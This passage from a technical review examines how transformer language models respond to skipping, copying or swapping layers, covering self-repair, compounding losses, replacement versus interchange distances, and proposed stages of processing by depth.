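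Part of the difference between tasks comes from the format of the test. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) compares multiple-choice and written answers on questions that the original model could answer in both formats. After pruning, models often failed to write an answer that they could still pick from a list. Picking the right option only requires it to score higher than a few alternatives, while writing the answer requires each of its tokens to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary. Pruning can also mean deleting individual weights, so this finding concerns the format more than the layers.

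The choice of data also affects which layers look dispensable. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026), a study of vision models, cites work by Kim and colleagues on Llama and Qwen in which the layers that appeared redundant varied substantially with the objective used to find them. A claim that a layer is redundant should therefore specify the task.

### Self-repair

A loss can also be small because later components change their output and make up for the missing one. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this self-repair in a 32-layer language model with 7 billion weights, using 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They looked at the logit of the model's top answer, which is its score before the model turns scores into probabilities.

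First they measured each attention part's direct effect, which is how much it added to that logit directly. They converted the vector that the part wrote to the residual stream into logits with the model's own final step, leaving everything else fixed. They then measured the total effect, which is how much the logit changed when they replaced the part's output with its output on a different prompt and let all the later components recompute. This replacement is gentler than skipping because later layers still receive a realistic vector.

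In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though the change might also have disrupted later layers. When McGrath and colleagues replaced the attention output of layer 18, for example, the attention part of layer 20 contributed more than before. They named this the Hydra effect. Some late MLPs, which lowered the logit of the top answer in the intact model, lowered it less once the attention output promoting that answer was replaced. At the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

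Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, repeated the test with single attention heads and ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the total change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes there was almost none, and sometimes the logit ended up higher than before.

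Some of this repair involves no other component at all. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new divisor $S'$ is smaller and everything left in the stream counts for more. For a head in the last layer of a model that runs attention and the MLP in parallel, nothing else can respond, and the change is

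$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

When a head is removed, normalisation can restore much of the correct token's lost logit while restoring very little of that token's lead over other tokens. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so rescaling seems to repair more than half of the loss. But the smaller divisor also raises the logits of competing tokens. A competitor at 13 that the head did not affect rises to 13.26, while the correct token falls to 14.79. The gap between them shrinks from 2 to 1.53, compared with 1.50 without any rescaling.

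Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate of about 30 percent for the contribution of normalisation. They calculated it as a share of the head's direct effect, capping values between 0 and 100 percent, but elsewhere describe it as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. The effect should be especially relevant to skipping, because skipping replaces an update with zeros. Replacing the output of one Pythia-160M head with zeros reduced the divisor on every token they examined, while replacing it with the head's output from other text did so on 91 percent of tokens.

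Rushing and Nanda trace another part of self-repair to components that normally cancel some of the removed component's effect. Suppose one component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. By the formula, self-repair is 0.7, even though no backup component has taken over the removed one's work. They found individual neurons in the last MLP that behave like this, and the neurons responsible differ between prompts.

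More recent work gives this explanation a larger role. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that compensation is always present as a counterweight, and that removing a component only releases it. Its experiments shift a component's signal in either direction by varying amounts, instead of only deleting it. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in intact models. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Mistral, neighbouring layers tended to write partly opposite vectors, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The second layer also corrected more when the first wrote more strongly. Skipping the first layer should therefore weaken the correction, which would make the skip less harmful. GPT-2 and Phi did not show the pattern, so it can't explain why GPT-2 tolerates missing layers.

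Real backups also exist. Researchers had already identified eight heads in GPT-2 small that help supply the right name in a sentence when the three heads that usually do so are missing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests whether removal experiments can find these backups. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone from the intact model placed a backup above a randomly chosen other head only 60 percent of the time, where chance is 50. Ranking them by how much their importance grew after the three main heads were removed raised this to 94 percent.

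### Why losses compound

The cost of removing one layer varies enormously within a model, and the cost of removing several is hard to predict from the single costs. These are some of the increases in perplexity that Garcia measured without any retraining:

| Model | Layers removed | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17 | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7 | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 73.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15, 17, 20 | 10.2% |
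| Qwen3-8B | 15, 17, 18, 19, 20 | 45.4% |
| GPT-2-Medium | 5 | 5.1% |
| GPT-2-Medium | 5, 15 | 11.8% |
| GPT-2-Medium | 5, 13, 15 | 22.3% |

Removing layer 6 of Qwen3-8B does nearly eight times as much damage as removing the adjacent layer 7. In GPT-2-Medium, removing layers 5, 13 and 15 separately worsens performance by 5.1, 6.5 and 5.4 percent, which adds up to 17.0 percent, but removing all three together worsens it by 22.3 percent. About one point of the excess arises because percentage increases compound, which brings the expected total to 18.0 percent. The remaining four points, roughly, come from the removals affecting each other.

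One reason is that removing two layers can shift the logits in the same direction. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits, so two equal shifts in the same direction together cause about four times the divergence of one. If the shifts are in unrelated directions, their divergences roughly add. Perplexity behaves in much the same way when the original model's probabilities fit the text well.

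Garcia's explanation is that each removal slightly alters the input to the remaining layers, so the next removal affects layers that already receive unfamiliar inputs. Gromov and colleagues similarly argue that removing early layers should do more harm than removing later ones, because the resulting error passes through more of the model.

Compensation can also run out. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten heads in Pythia-410M that retrieve information from earlier in the text, one by one. As they were removed, backup heads responded more strongly, and other heads that had been suppressing the retrieved token suppressed it less. By the tenth removal, almost no suppression remained, so compensation for further removals would have to come from the backup heads alone.

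### When a small loss means a small role

Three simple cases show why the drop in performance from skipping a layer is not enough to judge what the layer does. The sums in the table show how much an earlier and a later layer each contribute to the logit of the right answer. In every case, skipping the earlier layer lowers that logit by 0.1.

| Role of the earlier layer | Neither skipped | Earlier skipped | Later skipped | Both skipped |
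|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does little | 0.1 + 2 = 2.1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Has a backup | 2 + 0 = 2 | 1.9 | 2 | 0 |
| Has a counterweight | 2 − 1.9 = 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

In the first case, the earlier layer contributes little. In the second, it makes the whole contribution in the intact model, and the later layer adds 1.9 only when the earlier one is missing. In the third, the earlier layer writes as much as in the second, but the later layer cancels nearly all of it. The earlier layer's net contribution to this logit is then small, but other layers may use what it writes before the cancellation, so whether it "does little" depends on whether the phrase refers only to this logit.

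Skipping both layers distinguishes the cases. If the earlier layer does little, the loss from skipping both is the sum of the losses from skipping each. If the later layer is a backup, skipping either one alone does almost no harm, but skipping both removes the whole 2. If the later layer is a counterweight, skipping it alone raises the logit. Measuring the earlier layer's direct effect also helps, because it is small only in the first case. But a small direct effect isn't enough to show that a layer does little. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had almost no direct effect but large total effects. These layers matter because they supply information to later ones.

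If removing a layer barely hurts performance, it is fairly safe to infer that the layer plays a minor role, provided that its direct effect is also small and performance holds up when components that might compensate for it are removed too. This inference applies only to the abilities tested. A model that still does well on MMLU without a layer may need that layer for arithmetic. The inference is weaker if the model was retrained after the removal, because the remaining layers may have learned to do the missing layer's work.

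Garcia's results for GPT-2-Medium are consistent with backups, since the joint loss is larger than the separate losses combined. But errors that line up would produce the same pattern, and perplexity alone can't distinguish the two explanations. Most of the direct evidence for backups concerns attention heads or whole attention parts. Skipping a full layer also removes its MLP, and it is less clear how often another layer can make up for both.

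## Replacing one layer with a copy of another

Replacement swaps a layer for a copy of another layer, while skipping just removes it. When many layers were changed, replacement hurt performance much more than skipping did. The opposite would be expected if the middle layers all did roughly the same job.

### Filling the middle with copies of the centre layer

Sun and colleagues overwrote a growing block of middle layers with the weights of the centre layer, which is layer 16 in Llama2-7B and layer 12 in BERT-Large. As the block grew, scores in both models quickly fell to the level of random guessing. This is their main evidence that the middle layers perform different functions. The BERT result is especially informative because scores fell even though the model had some further training.

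Skipping the same layers did much less harm than replacing them with copies. Both variants lack the updates of the other middle layers, so the additional damage must come from what the copies write. In an appendix, Sun and colleagues examined the residual stream at a setting where skipping removes five layers of Llama2-7B. After skipping, the similarity between the streams at different depths followed the same pattern as in the intact model. With the copies in place, the streams became less similar, and the variance rose sharply in the last two layers. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the repeated layer pushing the stream out of the format that later layers can use. They compare it to a painter drawing wheels on the same canvas several times, which leaves the next painters with a canvas unlike any they have seen.

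### Two distances between layers

Copying one layer into many places is an extreme test. In the preprint *No Free Swap*, Garcia measures what happens when a copy replaces just one layer, and compares this with interchange. Write $p$ for the intact model's next-token probabilities, $p_{i\leftarrow j}$ for those of a model in which layer $j$'s weights overwrite layer $i$'s, and $p_{i\leftrightarrow j}$ for those of a model in which the two layers trade places. The two distances are

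$$d_{\text{repl}}(i,j) = \max\Big(\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{i\leftarrow j}),\ \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{j\leftarrow i})\Big)$$

$$d_{\text{int}}(i,j) = \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{i\leftrightarrow j})$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ averages over a set of prompts. Interchange needs only one measurement, because trading $i$ with $j$ is the same as trading $j$ with $i$. Replacement has two directions, and Garcia takes the worse one so that two layers count as similar only if each can stand in for the other. On Qwen3-8B, the worse direction typically does about one and a half times as much damage as the better one. Averaging the two instead leaves the ranking of pairs almost unchanged.

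Garcia calls this choice conservative for the comparison with interchange, but it favours interchange. Even so, a factor of one and a half is too small to explain the largest gaps between the two distances, which are at least fourfold.

### Which layers can stand in for each other

The replacement distances differ greatly between models. Garcia numbers layers from 0.

| Model | Pairs tested | Prompts | Closest pair | Below 0.05 | Below 0.10 |
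|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-Medium | all 276 | 100 of 128 tokens | 4 and 5 (0.036) | 18 | 98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31 adjacent | 100 of 64 tokens | 11 and 12 (0.005) | 27 | 27 |
| Qwen3-8B | 102, up to three apart | 500 of 128 tokens | 15 and 17 (0.171) | 0 | 0 |

In GPT-2-Medium, most pairs among layers 3 to 12 have a distance below 0.10. Garcia reports a distance above 2.0 for every pair that includes the first or last layer. That can't be right for the last layer, because the preprint also puts every adjacent pair except the first below 0.10, which would include layers 22 and 23.

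The scale has a more serious problem. For layers 4 and 5, the preprint lists a KL divergence of 0.036 in the worse direction and an average of 0.001 across both directions. KL divergence is never negative, so the average must be at least half the larger value, or 0.018. Garcia finds that the two measures rank the pairs almost identically, so the ranking within GPT-2-Medium is probably more reliable than any claim that depends on the 0.05 threshold.

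Results also vary between prompts. Replacement between layers 4 and 5 reached 0.25 on the worst prompt, about seven times the mean. The type of text matters too. On 500 prompts of encyclopedia prose, the closest neighbours in GPT-2-Medium were layers 1 and 2. The original prompts included code, dialogue and poetry, which Garcia thinks put more varied demands on the early layers.

The prompts may also account for some of the difference between Llama and Qwen. Qwen3-8B's closest pair under interchange scored 0.018 in an earlier run with fewer and shorter prompts, and 0.056 in the final run. But the two models' scores for their closest pairs under replacement differ by a factor of more than 30, which is hard to attribute to prompt length. Garcia suspects a difference in architecture but leaves the question open.

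In Qwen3-8B, however, 18 of the 102 pairs have an interchange distance below 0.10, all between layers 15 and 30. Swapping layers 25 and 26 has a modest effect (an interchange distance of 0.056), but replacing one with a copy of the other has a much larger one (a replacement distance of 0.334). This is what one would expect if the two layers make different contributions whose order matters little. The gap between the two distances appears mostly in neighbouring layers and nearly disappears for layers three places apart.

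Garcia states as a general finding that interchange never does more damage than replacement, but some of the preprint's own experiments contradict this. In two models with 152 million weights that Garcia trained from scratch, interchange usually did more damage than replacement when the layers were three or four places apart. This is not very surprising, since interchanging them also disturbs the layers in between.

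### Single attention heads

Garcia tested whether a few attention heads account for the similarity by copying one head at a time between the layers of five close pairs in GPT-2-Medium. All 80 replacements gave a KL divergence below 0.005. Garcia concludes that the similarity is spread evenly over the heads, so pruning heads instead of whole layers would have no advantage.

Copying one head may do little harm simply because one head is a small part of a layer. For layers 4 and 5, the average per head is 0.0015, which adds up to 0.024 over 16 heads. That is not far below the 0.036 for the whole layer, which also has an MLP. The experiment also lacks a control, since all five pairs were already similar. Heads from two dissimilar layers might give small values too.

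### How the gap grows in training

The developers of the Pythia models published copies saved at intervals during training. Garcia used 32 prompts to measure both distances for the 23 pairs of adjacent layers in each of two 24-layer Pythia models, then averaged $d_{\text{repl}} - d_{\text{int}}$. The average rose from 0.035 before training to 0.263 at the end in Pythia-410M, and from 0.034 to 0.403 in Pythia-1.4B, though not steadily in the latter.

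A natural reading is that layers begin with no particular roles and acquire them in training, which makes each one harder to replace while its exact position continues to matter less. This pattern is less general than the average gap suggests. At the end of training, the median gap was 0.148 in the smaller model and 0.067 in the larger one, while the largest gap was about 2 in both. Most neighbouring pairs in the larger model therefore have a small gap, and a few have a much larger one.

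The difference between the two distances also depends on their scale. If training made both ten times larger, the difference would grow tenfold even though their ratio stayed the same. Using the ratio avoids this problem, and in two 24-layer models that Garcia trained from scratch, the gap shrank relative to replacement distance as training continued. Averaged over layer pairs, interchange distance was about 0.4–0.5 times replacement distance after 5,000 steps and about 0.7–0.8 times after 30,000. Those models were small and briefly trained, so they don't overturn the Pythia result, but they make it unclear whether growing specialisation explains it.

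### Commuting layers and independent updates

Garcia uses interchange distance to choose which layers to remove. Garcia argues that if two layers commute, neither update depends much on the other, so the output is roughly $x + g_i(x) + g_j(x)$ and removing the smaller update will do little harm.

Identical layers, such as the two doubling layers in the earlier example, commute without being independent, so commuting does not show independence. The preprint's main text makes that inference, even though its appendix lists near-identical layers as one way to get a low interchange distance.

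Independence also doesn't imply that a layer can be removed with little loss. If two layers each add a fixed amount, they are fully independent, but removing either one loses everything it added. If anything, independence is a reason to expect a loss, because no other layer supplies the missing update. Garcia does not claim a guarantee and relies on the measured results.

### Choosing layers to remove

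The main result comes from Qwen3-8B, where removing three layers chosen by interchange distance raised perplexity by 10.2 percent, while removing three chosen by replacement distance raised it by 48.1 percent. On Llama-3.1-8B the two increases were nearly equal, at 40.3 percent for interchange and 39.1 percent for replacement. On Pythia-1.4B interchange distance again gave the smaller increase, 63.0 percent compared with 110.5 percent.

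As a baseline, choosing three layers at random caused 40.4 percent degradation on Llama, so neither distance helped there with three layers. On Qwen, random choice caused 17.2 percent degradation, far less than choosing by replacement. The 10.2 percent figure comes from a version that considered only layers 15 to 21. Choosing by interchange from the whole model caused 15.3 percent degradation, only slightly less than random choice.

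It is also unclear how the layers were selected on Qwen. The preprint's rule is to score each layer by its smallest distance to any partner and remove the lowest-scoring layers first. Given the published distances, the first layer removed should be 25 or 26 for interchange and 15 or 17 for replacement. In the comparison, it is 17 for interchange and 32 for replacement. Removing layer 17 does the least damage of any single removal in the comparison, and the rule as written might well have selected it using replacement distance. Perhaps the layers were chosen from earlier measurements, or the rule was applied to only some of the pairs.

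Another of Garcia's tests favours replacement. Across pairs of layers in Qwen3-8B, replacement distance had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the damage from removing a layer from the pair, compared with 0.62 for interchange distance. In Pythia-1.4B the correlations were 0.64 and 0.48. This doesn't strictly contradict the removal results, because a score can rank the whole stack well and still put a layer that is harmful to remove at the top of the removal list, but it makes it hard to say that interchange is the better guide in general.

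### Why one copy can be harmless and many ruinous

Replacing one layer with a copy of its neighbour often does little damage, as the low replacement distances in GPT-2-Medium and Llama-3.1-8B indicate. Garcia also found that GPT-2-Medium's perplexity rose by 6.6 percent with layer 4 in both places 4 and 5, and by 5.5 percent with layer 5 in both. Skipping layer 5 raised it by 5.1 percent, slightly less than either copy, even though layers 4 and 5 are the closest pair. Also using layer 14 in both places 14 and 15 brought the increase to 14.9 percent.

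A rough calculation shows how a small loss like this can turn into the collapse that Sun and colleagues observed. Suppose that $M$ layers in a row each add a vector of length 1, that any two of these vectors have cosine similarity $c$, and that a layer adds the same vector wherever it runs. Keep one layer, and either copy it into the other $M-1$ places or leave them empty. The squared distance from the correct result is

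$$E_{\text{copy}} = M(M-1)(1-c), \qquad E_{\text{skip}} = (M-1)\big(1+(M-2)c\big)$$

| Similarity $c$ | 2 layers: copy | 2 layers: skip | 10 layers: copy | 10 layers: skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 90 | 9 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 1 | 54 | 37.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 | 18 | 66.6 |

Copying one layer over others removes the overwritten layers' updates, as skipping does, and also applies the copied layer's update too many times. When the layers have little in common, the missing updates point in different directions, so their sum grows slowly with the number of layers. The repeated updates add up in full because they all point the same way.

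Whatever the value of $c$, the copying error for ten layers is 45 times the error for two. Small KL divergences grow roughly with the square of the change, so a pair with a replacement distance of 0.036 would suggest a divergence of about 1.6 for a run of ten, enough to multiply perplexity by about five. The assumptions won't hold exactly over a run this long. For example, a copied layer receives a stream that already contains its own update and may respond differently the next time. But the estimate shows that copying a layer once can be harmless even if a long run of copies ruins the model.

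Copying does worse than skipping whenever the similarity $c$ is below one half. The collapse of Llama2-7B therefore rules out near-identical middle layers, but their updates could still overlap a good deal. The GPT-2-Medium result, where copying was slightly worse than skipping, would correspond to a $c$ of around 0.4.

Llama-3.1-8B seems to be different. Replacing either layer 11 or layer 12 with a copy of the other produces a divergence of only 0.005, but skipping layer 11 raises perplexity by 9.2 percent, a much larger change. If both measurements are right, the model depends on what layer 11 does, and a copy of layer 12 does it almost as well. This is hard to reconcile with Patrawala and colleagues' finding that neighbouring layers in the Llama 3 family tend to write partly opposite vectors. Measuring perplexity with a copy of layer 12 in place of layer 11 would be a simple check.

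### Copies with small corrections

Another way to judge how much two layers differ is to replace one with a copy of the other and measure how much correction the copy needs to do the replaced layer's job. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried this in *SHARP* with the MLPs of Llama2-7B, to shrink the model for use on phones. They left the attention parts unchanged, so this is a less demanding test than replacing whole layers.

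Copying a single MLP into the next layer barely raised perplexity, except at the first and last layers. But when Wang and colleagues replaced 14 of the 32 MLPs at once, each with a copy of the one before it, perplexity on a set of mathematical texts rose from 3.0 to 2,171. Pruning layers in the same alternating pattern raised it only to 28.3. No MLP ran more than twice, so many separate errors, each of which does little harm alone, can ruin the model's predictions without any layer being repeated many times.

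The copies then received a correction. For each weight matrix $\Theta_j$ in the copied MLP, the corrected version is

$$\alpha\,\Theta_j + AB$$

where $\alpha$ is a single number and $A$ and $B$ are narrow matrices. The rank $r$ is the width of $A$ and limits how complicated the correction can be. At $r = 400$, the correction has about 13 percent as many numbers as the matrix it adjusts. Wang and colleagues first trained each corrected copy on its own, to give the same output as the original MLP when it received the same input. They then trained all the corrections together on text of the kind used in the test.

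| Version of Llama2-7B | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 |
| 14 copied MLPs, no correction | 2,171 |
| Rank 20, each copy trained on its own | 9.5 |
| Rank 400, each copy trained on its own | 4.8 |
| Rank 400, then trained together | 3.2 |

Training each correction separately is the better measure of how much neighbouring MLPs differ, because each one is trained only to imitate the original. They differ moderately by this measure. A rank-20 correction removes most of the damage but leaves perplexity at three times its original value, and a correction twenty times larger still leaves a clear gap. Training the corrections together also adapts the model to the test material, which makes the copies look better than they are. On one of the other datasets, the model corrected this way had a lower perplexity than the original, 4.3 against 4.5.

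Layers that behave similarly can have different weights. Wang and colleagues found that the weights of neighbouring MLPs differ a lot. When Garcia replaced both layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2-Medium with the average of their weights, the KL divergence was 1.85, about 50 times that of a plain copy. Reordering an MLP's neurons does not change what it computes, so averaging two MLPs position by position can mix unrelated neurons.

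The corrected copies recovered some abilities much better than others. After broader training on 0.7 billion tokens, the model with 14 corrected copies scored 92.6 on a test of scientific knowledge, close to the original's 94.1. On the GSM8K math problems, it scored 3.6, compared with the original's 14.2.

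## How layers differ and depend on each other by depth

Rearranging layers does the most harm at the start and end of a model. In GPT-2 and Pythia, the MLPs in the first half also responded differently to a swap than those in the second half. Several research groups explain such differences by dividing a model into stages, which are ranges of neighbouring layers that do similar work. If they are right, the order of layers within a stage might matter little, even though the order of the stages matters a great deal.

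### Four stages of inference

Lad and colleagues propose that layers fall into four stages by depth. They compared the residual stream at different depths and found blocks of neighbouring layers where it was similar, then studied what the layers at each depth do.

| Stage | Proposed work | Main measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins pieces of words and names | Attention to nearby tokens is high |
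| Feature engineering | Builds up information about meaning | Tests for word meaning do best |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns this information into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common |
| Residual sharpening | Removes unlikely candidates | Neurons that suppress particular tokens take over |

The first stage is named for undoing the split into tokens. A word like "refurbishments" may reach the model in several pieces, and attention has to bring them together before later layers can work on the whole word. Lad and colleagues measured how much attention each layer gives to the previous five tokens and found that the share fell with depth. In Pythia 2.8B, they also found an attention head in layer 2 that carries information from the earlier pieces of a word to its last piece, but doesn't do this for tokens that don't form a word. They treat the first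 layer as an extension of the step that converts tokens into vectors, which would explain why moving or deleting it ruins every model.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) points out that attention to nearby tokens may fall in later layers because those layers attend to tokens further back, or because they spread their attention over more tokens.

The evidence for feature engineering comes from probes, simple classifiers that Lad and colleagues trained on the residual stream at each layer. The probes predicted whether a word such as "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences. Their accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. Accurate probes show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Patching can test whether it does, by copying a vector from one run of the model into another and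 checking whether the output changes. Lad and colleagues list a strong response to patching as a sign of feature engineering, but for direct support they rely on earlier studies that traced factual knowledge to MLPs in the middle layers.

The logit lens is a way to see when the information turns into a prediction. It applies the model's final step to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as if the remaining layers added nothing. In this test, predictions from layers up to about the middle of the model were spread over many tokens. After that, they narrowed and approached the model's final prediction.

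Individual neurons give a more specific picture of this change. Each neuron in an MLP writes a fixed vector $w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. Multiplying this vector by $W_U$, the matrix that converts the residual stream into logits, gives the neuron's effect on every token in the vocabulary:

$$W_U\,w_{\text{out}}$$

Most neurons change many logits slightly, but prediction neurons strongly raise a few and suppression neurons strongly lower a few. Across 16 models, prediction neurons appeared around the middle of the network and were most common at about 85 percent of the depth. The logit-lens predictions approached the final ones fastest where prediction neurons became more common. Suppression neurons outnumbered prediction neurons in the last few layers, where the MLPs' updates also grew larger.

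Lad and colleagues call the third stage "ensembling" because they think many neurons contribute to the same prediction. To test this, they trained probes on 32 neurons in GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes that combined several prediction neurons did better than any single neuron, which supports the idea of an ensemble. They sometimes also did better than the model, but that comparison favors the probes because they had to learn only this one distinction.

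Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between the stages are approximate. One layer can show signs of more than one stage, and a single token may depart from the average course. The last stage may also depend on the task. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to models completing short stories about family relations. The predictions narrowed as expected but spread out again in the final layers. Curth and colleagues suggest that these layers may make the model's confidence more realistic, which is nearly the opposite of sharpening.

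### Mixing, compression and refinement

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) divides a model's layers into three phases based on the length of the first token's vector. This token is usually a marker for the beginning of the text. Within the first few layers, its vector suddenly becomes 1,000 to 10,000 times longer. Near the end of the model, the other tokens' vectors grow until the first token's vector is less than ten times as long as theirs.

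In the mixing phase, which lasts for up to 20 percent of the depth, attention spreads widely over the text. When the vector at the first position becomes very long, many heads start to attend mostly to it. Researchers call this an attention sink. These heads take almost nothing from that position, so they add little to the residual stream. The sinks persist until about 85 percent of the depth. In the remaining layers, heads tend to attend to particular positions, such as the current token or the one before it.

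To test whether the long vector causes the sinks, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first layer's MLP adds at the first position in Llama 3 8B. The vector stayed at a normal length, and no sinks formed at any depth. One layer's update at one position therefore affects attention throughout the model, which may partly explain why Llama models perform badly when their first layers are changed. Some other models build up the long vector over more than one layer, so removing a single contribution has only a partial effect.

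The middle phase is called compression because a single direction comes to dominate the residual stream. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first vector and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The share of the total squared length that lies along the dominant direction is at least

$$\frac{M+\alpha R}{M+R}$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other vectors line up with the first. If the first vector is 1,000 times longer than each of 100 others, the share is at least 99.99 percent even when $\alpha$ is zero. This is true whatever the other vectors look like. Compression in this sense doesn't show that the model has discarded information about the words themselves.

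In both accounts, information about meaning is easiest to read in the middle of the model, and next-token predictions improve most later on. But Lad and colleagues describe early attention as local, while Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe it as diffuse and find the most sharply local heads near the end, especially in models with rotary position encoding, a common way of representing word order. Attention sinks could explain some of this disagreement. A head that sends most of its attention to the first position has less left for nearby tokens, so the decline in local attention that Lad and colleagues measured does not necessarily mean that deeper layers gather more distant context.

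The phases also depend on the model's design. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) reports that a standard transformer showed all three phases, but compression was milder in versions with modified attention.

### How much later layers use earlier ones

The stages describe what layers tend to do, but the effect of reordering depends on whether layers use one another's updates. Csordás and colleagues measured this dependence in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They used GSM8K problems because math had been especially sensitive to rearranging layers. Most of their main plots use only 10 problems.

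They began with the size of each update relative to the residual stream:

$$\frac{\lVert g_l(x_l)\rVert}{\lVert x_l\rVert}$$

In Llama 3.1 70B, this ratio stayed fairly steady through the first half, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. Attention showed the largest drop. Some decline is normal, because the stream gets longer as layers add to it while normalisation keeps each layer's input at a standard scale. But the stream grows gradually, so its growth doesn't explain a sudden drop. The updates also changed direction at about the same depth. In much of the first half, they pointed partly against the existing stream and so removed something from it, while in the second half they mostly reinforced it.

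To measure dependence, Csordás and colleagues ran the same text with and without layer $s$. Write $\bar{x}_l$ for the input of a later layer $l$ when the model skips layer $s$. The relative change in layer $l$'s update is

$$\frac{\lVert g_l(x_l)-g_l(\bar{x}_l)\rVert}{\lVert g_l(x_l)\rVert}, \qquad l>s$$

A value of 0 means layer $l$ adds exactly what it added before, and a value of 1 means its update has changed by as much as its own length. They took the largest value over all tokens and problems so that a dependence would count even if it rarely mattered.

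For neighbouring layers, the numerator is the length of the first bracket in the earlier formula for $D$. It therefore measures all the immediate error from running the two layers in parallel with full updates, but only part of the error from swapping them.

Skipping a layer in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B changed the updates of many later layers considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them little. Yet the largest change in the output probabilities was about as big when a late layer was skipped as when an early one was. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half does important work in which each layer depends little on the others. Because they measured only the largest change, the result means that late layers matter for some predictions, not necessarily for most. It is therefore consistent with the small average losses that other researchers found when they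 removed some of these layers.

Csordás and colleagues also measured each layer's effect on later predictions separately from its effect on the current one. They chose a position in the text, skipped a layer at that position and all earlier positions, and measured the effect only on the tokens after it. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model now had almost no effect, apart from a few layers at the very top. A layer can influence later positions only through the attention of the layers above it, so this effect has to shrink towards the end of the model. But it fell sharply near the middle, where about 40 layers of attention still remained.

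The logit lens's predictions began to approach the model's final predictions at about the depth where layers stopped affecting later tokens. Csordás and colleagues therefore describe the second half of the layers as refining the current prediction instead of computing results for later use.

"Refining" may understate what these layers do when a model writes an answer. The text stayed fixed in these experiments, so a changed prediction could not alter the words that followed. When the model generates text, a small change in probability can decide which digit it writes, and every later step builds on that digit. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that removing middle and deep layers is especially harmful to reasoning and generation, while shallow layers matter most for retrieval and for the probabilities the model assigns to text. In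 a regression on 132 base models, Csordás and colleagues found that greater depth predicted higher benchmark scores, even after controlling for width.

They also looked for direct connections between pairs of layers by subtracting one layer's update from the input of a later layer, without letting the change pass through the layers in between. The strong connections were sparse, particularly those that affected later tokens, and the connected layers were not always close together. This may help explain why models tolerate swaps of neighbouring layers better than longer shuffles. If layer 20 depends on layer 10, swapping layers 10 and 11 still leaves layer 10 ahead of layer 20.

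Llama 3.1 8B and 405B gave similar results, and so did the instruction-tuned 70B model. The contrast between the halves was weaker in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. In Qwen3-32B, by contrast, the early layers seemed to make little use of what the model had computed at earlier tokens, and the model began to integrate information across tokens only around layer 40 of 64. A single layer appeared to move most of the information from earlier positions to later ones. Reordering might therefore affect this model quite differently, though Csordás and colleagues did not test that.

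Their midpoint also fits poorly with the phases proposed by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, who think mixing largely stops at 20 percent of the depth. In Llama 3.1 70B, layers well beyond that point still had a clear effect on later tokens. Attention sinks probably reduce the exchange of information between tokens without ending it. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that sinks in the middle layers varied in strength with the prompt.

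### Whether harder problems use more layers

If a model solves a problem in steps, and each step needs the result of the one before, then a problem with more steps should need more layers. Csordás and colleagues looked for this in MATH, a set of competition problems graded by difficulty, and in MQuAKE, whose questions require the model to combine up to four facts. They summarised the use of depth in one score:

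$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

Here $e_l$ is the importance of layer $l$, judged by its effect on later tokens. In a four-layer model, importances of 4, 3, 2 and 1 give a score of 2, while importances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a score of 3. In tests with 20 examples per difficulty level, the score did not rise with harder MATH problems or with more facts to combine.

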